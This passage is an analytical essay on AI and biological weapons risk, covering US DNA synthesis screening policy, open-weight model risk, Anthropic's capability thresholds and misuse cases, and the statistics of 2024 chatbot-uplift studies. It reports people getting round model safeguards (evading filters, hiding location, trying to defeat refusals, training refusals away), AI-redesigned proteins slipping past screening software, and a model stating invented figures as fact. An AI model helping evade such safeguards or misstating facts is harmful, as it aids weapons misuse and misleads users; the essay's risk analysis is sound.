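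Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that companies could choose to use. In 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which described screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

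That arrangement relied largely on suppliers declaring that they complied. In May 2025 a new executive order told agencies to revise or replace it, and on 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, notes that the policy arrived 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

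People and institutions with federal life-science funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. An approved supplier must:

- send every order above a set length to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- confirm who its customers are
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

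*National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, by the research-training company CITI Program, adds that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will test the screening systems by attacking them itself instead of relying on suppliers' claims. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

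These penalties are real, but they apply only to people who take federal money. NTI stresses that the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, though they don't have to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they compete with firms that do.

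Kevin Esvelt makes a similar complaint in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal *Science*. He welcomes the new US rules on synthetic DNA, which he expects to make misuse harder. He hopes they will push companies to screen all their customers, so that skilled people working alone find it harder to get what they need. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

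Amodei worries about a loner with a chatbot, who usually wouldn't have a federal research grant. The new policy would affect that person only if suppliers did more than it requires. This is a problem for the argument that current models add little, because the claim in 2026 that downstream defences make the model's help unimportant depends partly on defences that Congress has yet to create.

Congress may well require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, because the idea has unusually wide support. NTI wants lawmakers to merge a House bill and a Senate bill into a law covering every supplier, whoever the buyer is. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, describes a bill by the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require all suppliers selling to American customers to screen, with audits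 and adversarial tests. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. Leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter. The AI executives evidently aren't conceding that their models are harmless, since they want screening as well as safeguards on models. Sceptics mostly want screening instead of those safeguards.

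American law would not bind foreign suppliers, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests it might influence them. If selling to American customers required screening, many foreign companies might adopt the practice without a treaty. She also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Screening also needs constant upkeep. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some protein sequences that AI tools had redesigned got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would have been dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the paper came out. Still, the study shows that AI can weaken the screening that is supposed to limit how much AI's help matters.

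*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers. It also aims for 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, while honest customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily. Funders usually set ambitious goals, so present coverage is probably a good deal lower. Even if the field met these goals, up to a fifth of companies might not screen, so it is hard to treat screening as a sufficient barrier on its own.

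### RAND's nine measures

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, calls screening only one tool among many, partly because people can alter an organism's DNA without ordering synthetic DNA from a company. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

RAND researchers took a similarly broad view in August 2026, when they proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups the measures under four aims:

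- managing access to information that could fall into the wrong hands
- disrupting access to the materials for a weapon
- detecting signs of misuse early
- deterring people from trying.

Public health preparedness appears under deterrence, which is unusual. Presumably, an attack achieves less against a country that can respond quickly. Unlike a threat of punishment, this might deter even someone who doesn't mind dying.

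RAND's list only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it includes managing access to information as well as the downstream approach of disrupting access to materials. The report also recommends protecting some of the biological data and tools that scientists now share freely. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that she worries more about open tools from universities and research institutes than about drug companies' tools, which are mostly private already. She proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets most prone to misuse. Restrictions could slow medical research, which is roughly what defenders of open models have complained about all along.

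Guerra also said that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which supports the view that current models add little. But her team thinks AI agents are reducing the expertise a person needs, and she concludes that society should build several layers of defence now. The marginal risk could be small today, and this could still be the best time to prepare.

### Many small steps

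A problem with marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that one novice in a thousand could complete some harmful task with a search engine, and that each new model makes success 25% more likely than the model before. No single release would look alarming, and a study would need a huge number of participants to detect the change. After four releases, though, novices would succeed about 2.4 times as often as they did at the start.

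The choice of reference point can hide a rise in total risk. Kapoor and colleagues let analysts compare an open model with a closed one, which is a fair way to assess openness. But a developer can then defend an open release by pointing out that an equally capable closed model is already on sale. A few months later, a competitor can defend a slightly better closed model by pointing out that the open one has been released and can't be recalled. Each developer may be right about the marginal risk of its own model while the total risk increases.

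Different decisions call for different comparisons. A company deciding whether to publish one more model can reasonably compare the world with that model to the world without it, because holding it back leaves all the other models available. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or DNA screening needs to know the total rise in risk since before chatbots. The second and sixth steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework arguably require the analyst to state which comparison is in use.

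That is a good answer for one company, but it doesn't address the combined effect of many. A factory in a city full of factories can show that its own smoke makes no measurable difference to the air, but people don't usually conclude that nobody should regulate smoke. If many developers each add a little, someone has to measure the total, and one way to do that is to compare models with the tools of 2021, as OpenAI does.

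### When nobody has found the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models across several kinds of misuse. This finding left open whether the risk was large or small, so critics are right to object when people infer from it that the risk is small.

A lack of evidence that models add much counts for something if people have looked properly. The claim that malicious users had not automated the search for software flaws had fairly weak support, since successful criminals seldom publish their methods. A controlled comparison of chatbots with web search is a better test, provided it involves enough people to detect an effect that matters.

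Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restraint rests partly on the missing evidence and partly on who should carry the burden of proof. Open models let outside researchers study how AI works, let small companies build on it and keep a few large firms from deciding how everyone may use it. Making developers liable for what others do with an open model would, they argue, amount to a ban, because developers can't control those users. The post on AI as Normal Technology therefore advises policymakers to be wary of rules that would give up these benefits without reducing harm. It also calls for investment in early-warning indicators.

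The US government took a similar position. President Biden's executive order on AI had left the question of open weights undecided and asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to consult the public. NTIA's July 2024 report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, is organised around marginal risks and marginal benefits in areas ranging from public safety to competition. NTIA found it hard to predict the future capabilities of open models, and thought that even with perfect predictions, quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult".

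NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the situation and gather better evidence to inform any later action. It proposed watching for "leading indicators" that future open models might become dangerous, such as the abilities of the best closed models, which open models would probably match within months or years. It also admitted that its report didn't cover many capable open models because they had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the size below which the order didn't apply, and that smaller models were steadily catching up with larger ones.

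### Weights that nobody can recall

Monitoring works if there is time to act on a warning. A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can restrict or withdraw access, but with an open model it can only stop distributing new copies. A mistaken open release is therefore permanent, which is the best reason for caution even when the evidence of harm is limited. This point is especially hard for Kapoor and colleagues to answer because their method excludes unknown risks, and an unforeseen danger is what would make a developer want to recall the weights.

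The amount of warning depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and the people and companies who wrote to NTIA in 2024 disagreed about the gap. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, said six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was shrinking. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Meta's Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, thought the answer depended mainly on who was willing to pay.

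These figures are now more than two years old, and several came from organisations with something to gain from the answer. They are also based on general tests, and an open model that trails by a year overall could trail by more or less than that in biology.

Even the longest gap between closed and open models that NTIA's correspondents saw in 2024 is short compared with the time government can take to act. The order to replace the American screening rules came in May 2025, and the replacement takes full effect 29 months later, in October 2027. If a closed model had shown a dangerous new ability on the day of the order, and open models had trailed by a year and a half, an open model would have had the same ability about eleven months before the new rules were fully in force.

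Defenders of open weights have two replies. The first is that models already released will remain available, including the altered Llama 2 that Gopal and colleagues tested, so restricting the next model helps only to the extent that it would add marginal risk. The second is that closed models are less controllable than they look. Users who adapt a closed model through its developer's service can sometimes weaken its safeguards, and some of the researchers in the cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 got round Claude's restrictions. Downstream defences work against all of these people, whatever model they use.

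Both replies are sound within limits, but the first weakens as models improve, because each new model adds more. The second supports building the downstream defences quickly. Holding back an open model for a year would give the people building those defences an extra year, which is less than half the time the American screening rules will have taken.

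## The case that the danger lies in helping skilled people

Some biosecurity researchers worry more about AI helping trained scientists, well-funded groups and states than about the untrained loner who is the subject of most debate about chatbots and weapons. They think the loner will fail however well a chatbot explains things, because the work takes practice, equipment and materials. The scientists, groups and states can already do much of that work, and AI could make them faster or more inventive.

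The best-known holder of this view is Filippa Lentzos, who thinks AI amplifies the expertise skilled people already have. In Digi24's account of the Guardian's reporting, she says that information is only part of the problem and that an attacker still needs hands-on experience, materials and a way to test and produce the agent. Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek account of the same reporting, adds that she is most concerned today about organisations and states with experienced scientists and secure laboratories.

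Past state weapons programmes give some support to this view. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University told the Guardian that they depended on know-how that nobody could pass on as instructions. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in Georgetown's international affairs journal, similarly disputes the idea that AI reduces the skill needed to make a weapon. It argues that analysts overrate written knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge, the work of connecting one stage to the next, and the lasting organisation that a programme needs. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* adds that AI's usefulness depends partly on an actor's "absorptive capacity", their ability to use the help they get.

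If a baking tutor sometimes gives the wrong oven temperature, an experienced baker will notice and ignore it, while a beginner will follow it and burn the loaf. Gopal and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when their altered Llama 2 was a good guide only for people who could recognise its false answers.

Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich told the Guardian that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but wouldn't have the uranium. He thinks biology is the same, and that AI won't make much difference to someone who already has the materials and facilities. If he is right, AI does little for loners or for the best-equipped states. Its help would matter most to people in between, such as a group with a working laboratory and competent biologists but no specialist in the agent it wants.

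### Saving time and making something new

Skilled people could use AI in two ways, and only one supports the claim that catastrophe requires more than expert-level assistance. The other is to speed up work they could do themselves. For example, a virologist who would need a month to review the literature and plan a set of experiments might finish in a day with a model's help. Expert-level help is enough to save her that time, and lesser help would save her some of it.

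A model could also help a skilled person make an agent that no specialist could have designed, perhaps one that resists every existing treatment. That would take beyond-expert assistance, and Digi24 reports that experts consider it a longer-term risk. In a Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis, published by Enikos, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. He thinks this could change with models built specifically for biological research, some of which can already generate genomes for viruses that never existed in nature. The first such viruses infect only bacteria.

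Many research ideas fail, so a team that can explore twenty in the time one used to take may find something nobody has found before, even if the model never does anything a good specialist couldn't do. A developer that watches only for superhuman insight could miss this danger.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company's June report on their abilities and risks, defines separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. A model has *CB-2* capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons. With its help, a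 well-resourced team could go from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

CB-1 therefore covers the people Amodei worries about and CB-2 covers those Lentzos worries about, but there is a gap between them. A model that makes an expert team much faster, without replacing a world-leading specialist, may not reach CB-2. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be roughly in this position. It treated the model as CB-1, though it couldn't be sure the model qualified, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop new biological weapons faster and "materially increase their chances of success".

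According to ConductAtlas, CB-2 previously referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic describes the May 2026 change in wording as a clarification. Read plainly, the old phrase might cover a model that materially improves an expert team's chances. Anthropic may always have meant the new, narrower test, but that test leaves out some of what people who worry about skilled attackers have in mind.

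### What the tests of Mythos 5 found

The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts on the fungus involved or on resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

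Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. But the study had only six pairs, so one or two unusually good generalists could have produced this result. No pair worked without the model, so the graders had to estimate how much time it saved. The pairs also only wrote plans, which nobody tested in a greenhouse.

In a trial closer to misuse, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least in acquiring and producing the agent, the stages that sceptics say hold attackers back. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

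Anthropic also gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and had three others work with only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, although ten people is a small trial. This position gets more support from Anthropic's remark that the model helped users more if they knew more about science and how to use the model well. Experts also seemed to gain more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, but the difference was not statistically significant.

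The model's faults may explain this. Reviewers called it a force multiplier for the speed and breadth of expert research, and two biology experts rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. But it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and its first plans were too optimistic. It occasionally made errors that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. In the chemistry tests it stated invented figures as confidently as real ones, and users could tell them apart only by recalculating them, which a specialist can do but a beginner mostly can't.

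Later models haven't changed Anthropic's formal judgement. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. An outside critique on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that this model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. The judgement may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may have scored below its best. They were most troubled that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other risks.

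These criticisms are fair, and Anthropic itself called the judgement much less clear than earlier ones. It wrote of Mythos 5 that replacing a world-class expert "may now be possible in a few areas". A company that sets its own threshold and is unsure whether its model has crossed it should want someone outside the company to check.

### Five cases from September 2026

The tests measured what skilled people could do with a model, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave some evidence of what they were already trying to do. It is the source of the five cases Digi24 describes, in which researchers used Claude for potentially dangerous work. All of the researchers were outside the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Chinese-language account of Australian reporting.

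In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was going to do the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

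Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical. In a third case, somebody used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

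In one of the other two cases, a researcher was building a system to design molecules from animal venoms. Painkillers were a stated goal, but the system could also have produced paralysing agents. In the other, a researcher was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

All five cases fit the worry about saving experts time better than the worry about new weapons. The researchers got help with planning, analysis and writing, and the report doesn't show that Claude gave any of them an idea an expert couldn't have had. Preparing a grant application in an hour is remarkable, but the experiments that follow would take as long as before. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts,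 most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic could establish what the researchers asked for, which models answered and, in several cases, that a state was supporting the work. It couldn't establish the work's purpose, and wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries partly because naming them could put the scientists at risk. It took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to worrying states routinely get round its controls, not that an attack was imminent. The title of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* goes well beyond what Anthropic established, though the article explains that research on a new vaccine could look a lot like making a weapon.

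The secrecy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whatever they are studying. Someone who describes a toxin vaguely might be concealing a weapon, or might be a scientist taking ordinary care with a confidential project.

Vaccine researchers and weapons researchers both need to know what makes a virus spread and cause disease, so they may run the same analysis and ask the same questions. For example, Digi24 reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained an AI system in 2025 to predict how sea-snail toxins act on human cells, which could help with antidotes. American officials became concerned when Chinese researchers used the results to build a tool for designing new toxins. The Chinese researchers said they only wanted to develop medicines.

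Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A chatbot that asked them about their intentions would have got honest but misleading answers.

### Few people with less to learn

There are far fewer trained people than chatbot users, but each starts closer to success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding and AI triples it, while a trained person has a one in 20 chance and AI doubles it. AI then adds 0.02 percentage points to the novice's chance and 5 points to the trained person's, so helping novices adds more danger only if they outnumber trained attackers by more than 250 to one. They might, since motivated people rarely have deep biological expertise and resources,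 according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

Skilled people should also be easier to watch. They work in laboratories with colleagues, funders and safety officers, and the new American rules on synthetic DNA apply to researchers who take federal money. But a scientist's job also gives him a legitimate reason to order materials he could use in an attack. Bruce Ivins, one of the rare skilled attackers whom Amodei names, had access to highly secure laboratories through his work for the US government. The FBI held him solely responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The letters killed five people, far short of a catastrophe, but they show that supervision can fail.

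Anthropic wants to keep AI's strongest biological abilities for vetted users, because filters can't detect intentions. Vetting should keep out most loners and many foreign laboratories, but Ivins would probably have passed. The system would still leave a record of what vetted users had asked, which a library doesn't.

Watching a state is harder, because the state supervises its own scientists. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated and determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model, though it doesn't believe states are making this a priority. AI might also make a secret programme easier to hide if it let fifty people do the work of several hundred. But a state has a reason not to release anything contagious, because the disease could spread to its own cities. Part of the danger from state laboratories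 is accidental release, which isn't misuse.

Not everyone in national security considers skilled people the main danger. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and for states. The experts may be wrong, but they evidently didn't think that novices were bound to fail.

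The argument also depends on a clearer line between novices and experts than there is. According to Digi24, police in 2025 investigated an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look up how to make the poison ricin. A doctor has years of scientific training but isn't a weapons specialist. Nobody has established whether the answers helped.

People who worry mainly about skilled attackers can accept most of what sceptics say about novices, including that a lack of materials and practice stops them more than a lack of knowledge does. But they must reject the claim that models give little help to anyone, and the tests of Mythos 5 support them on this, at least for work on paper. They also agree with Amodei and Esvelt that an AI system needn't surpass the best specialists to be dangerous, since saving an expert team months of work could be enough.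 Amodei shares their concern about skilled attackers, and has written that AI may let people who already have expertise cause destruction on a larger scale.

The claim that novices will fail is the part of this case most likely to become outdated. Lianhe Zaobao reports that experts expect the practical barriers to fall as laboratories become more automated. A machine that did the delicate work would help a novice far more than a virologist, who can already do it.

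## The 2024 studies comparing chatbots with web search

Researchers can test whether a chatbot tells an attacker much that a search engine wouldn't, at least in written exercises. RAND published one such test in January 2024, OpenAI published another at the end of that month, and Meta described a third in July, in the paper that introduced its Llama 3 models. All three organisations gave some people a language model and internet access, gave others only internet access, and had specialists mark what they wrote. None found a statistically significant gain from the model.

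RAND tested two models available in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4, so the results can't establish what a 2026 model adds. The studies still matter because they were once the best evidence that chatbots added little, and because people drew conclusions from them that studies of this size couldn't support.

### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study in which teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In one of the four scenarios the team was a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and in another it was a private military company preparing the ground for an army's campaign. The other two involved terrorist groups. Twelve teams took part, three per scenario. One had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet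 and LLM B. RAND didn't name the models because it didn't want readers to draw conclusions about particular products.

The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models, though not all members were specialists in bioterrorism. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging biological feasibility and four judging operational feasibility. They scored the plans alone, met for two days to debate the scores, and then scored the plans again.

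RAND combined the two marks into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root, which makes sense because an attack fails if either half fails. A plan with marks of 5 and 1 scores 2.2 rather than the simple average of 3.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. Those with LLM A averaged 0.12 points more (*p* = 0.87), and those with LLM B averaged 0.56 points less (*p* = 0.25). The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, and neither gap was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The best of the 12 plans scored 5.11, below the 7 at which the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

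The chat logs and the teams' accounts help explain this. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. One team said LLM A saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. LLM B answered more readily, but it was slow, and some users spent so long checking its answers that they doubted it helped. RAND was therefore testing the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't examine models without guardrails, so their result has little bearing on an open-weight model whose refusals a user has trained away.

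Teams using LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility (*p* = 0.14), but 0.50 lower on biology (*p* = 0.68). The researchers thought the operational gain might well be due to chance, since testing two models on two kinds of score gave four opportunities for an apparent gain. That is reasonable, but with four teams on each side, a real gain would also have been hard to distinguish from chance.

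RAND also ran three extra teams on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and although they had a language model, they got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, which RAND called the black cell, was expert at using language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it got the highest score, 5.24. RAND attributed this score to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model, and concluded that a team's makeup mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

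That conclusion is plausible, but the black cell is weak evidence for it. The team started and finished later than the others, only four experts scored its plan, and it skipped the two-day meeting, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put it behind the best of the ordinary teams. The extra teams also had no internet-only counterparts, so we don't know how they would have done without a model. Still, people with no training in biology wrote one of the best plans, which suggests that diligence can make up for a lot of missing expertise, at least in a written plan.

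### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each question concerned a different agent so that nobody learned a complete process. Participants had five hours, and most needed about three. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions, then marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

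Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer included, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The model didn't save time, make the answers more inventive or make the questions feel easier. OpenAI also warned that the gain in completeness might only reflect the length of chatbot answers, since people using a search engine don't always write down every detail.

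On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts who had only the internet. People who worry about novices would expect this, though the groups were small. The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, which would support concern about skilled people, but some of that difference may come from the model's safeguards. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

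Two other features of the design probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. The model had no tools, such as web browsing, and participants could choose whether to use it, and a few never did. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers might also wrongly dismiss a chatbot, so giving participants the choice was arguably realistic.

RAND and OpenAI drew different conclusions from their January studies, which people often cite together. RAND concluded that the models of 2023 could not usefully help with planning a biological attack. OpenAI thought its results indicated that GPT-4 without refusals *may* help experts access information about biological threats, and called for more research.

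### A footnote and its critic

OpenAI's researchers tested each measure on each question separately, for experts and for students. The more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that at least one looks significant by luck. If a model is useless and researchers run ten independent tests at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has to pass at 0.5%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss.

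The researchers added in a footnote that if they had assessed only total accuracy, and so hadn't needed the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". They almost certainly meant the experts' 0.88-point gain, since the students' gain was much smaller.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, drew attention to this footnote in his newsletter. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons without a clear prediction, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. The natural test, he argued, was to combine the accuracy scores and compare the two groups once, and by OpenAI's own account the result would have been significant. Marcus thought the mistake was probably accidental, but said it had led OpenAI to underreport a risk.

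He is right that the Bonferroni correction was too strict here, because the same people answered all five questions and the tests weren't really independent. But OpenAI measured five outcomes and doesn't say that it chose total accuracy as the main one before seeing the data. Researchers who choose their main test after seeing which one succeeds are also fishing for a result. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement and are easier to pass than the usual two-sided kind. The footnote suggests that GPT-4 probably helped the experts, but doesn't establish that it did.

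Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five questions, and compared this to tossing five tails in a row, which has a one in 32 chance. But unlike coin tosses, the scores weren't independent. If the 25 experts who got the model happened to be slightly better biologists, they would have tended to do better on every question.

He also pointed out that on one question, four of the 25 experts with the model scored at least eight out of ten, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is four times as many, but only five people in total. If the model had made no difference and those five had fallen into the two groups at random, at least four would have been in the model group about 17% of the time.

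Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single test, fixed in advance, with no correction. That would have settled most of the argument about the footnote. OpenAI partly agreed with the principle. It intended the study as a tripwire, and wrote that standard statistics guard mainly against false alarms, while for a tripwire a missed danger may be far worse.

### What 25 people in each group can show

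Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose judges mark loaves out of ten, and 25 bakers have a cookbook while another 25 have the cookbook and the tutor. Among bakers with the same help, the marks vary with a *standard deviation* of 2 points, which means that roughly two-thirds of them are within 2 points of the average. The researchers run a one-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of noticing the tutor's effect. The smallest effect they can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is

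(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70

The first number comes from the 5% significance level, the second from the 80% power, and the square root from the size of the groups. Here, 0.70 standard deviations is 1.4 marks. Correcting for ten comparisons cuts the significance level to 0.5%, which raises the first number to 2.576, so the tutor has to add nearly two marks. OpenAI's study had five measures, five questions and two groups of people, which would make fifty comparisons if the correction covered them all.

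| Comparisons | Level for each test | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time | The same in marks | Chance of detecting a real gain of 0.88 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 standard deviations | 1.4 | about 45% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 standard deviations | 1.9 | about 15% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 standard deviations | 2.2 | about 5% |

The standard deviation of 2 is invented, but the example shows how easily a study can miss a gain the size of the one OpenAI saw among experts. If a tutor really added 0.88 marks, researchers with 25 bakers in each group would usually find no significant difference, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. If they corrected for ten comparisons, they would miss the gain about 17 times in 20. They would need about 64 bakers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

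"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they are usually compatible with many other possibilities too. In RAND's combined result, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a loss of a little over a point to a gain of about 0.8, which is nearly a quarter of the internet-only teams' average score.

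Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. That may be an underestimate, because halving the size of an effect usually means quadrupling the sample needed to detect it. By that rule, they would need about twenty times as many teams. RAND's sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 36 people in the main comparison produced only 12 plans.

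OpenAI's description of its result as "at most a mild uplift" has a similar problem, because "at most" implies an upper limit. If the experts' gain only just passed the uncorrected test, the data would have been consistent with any gain from zero to about 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. Few people would call a 1.9-point gain mild, whether or not it is dangerous.

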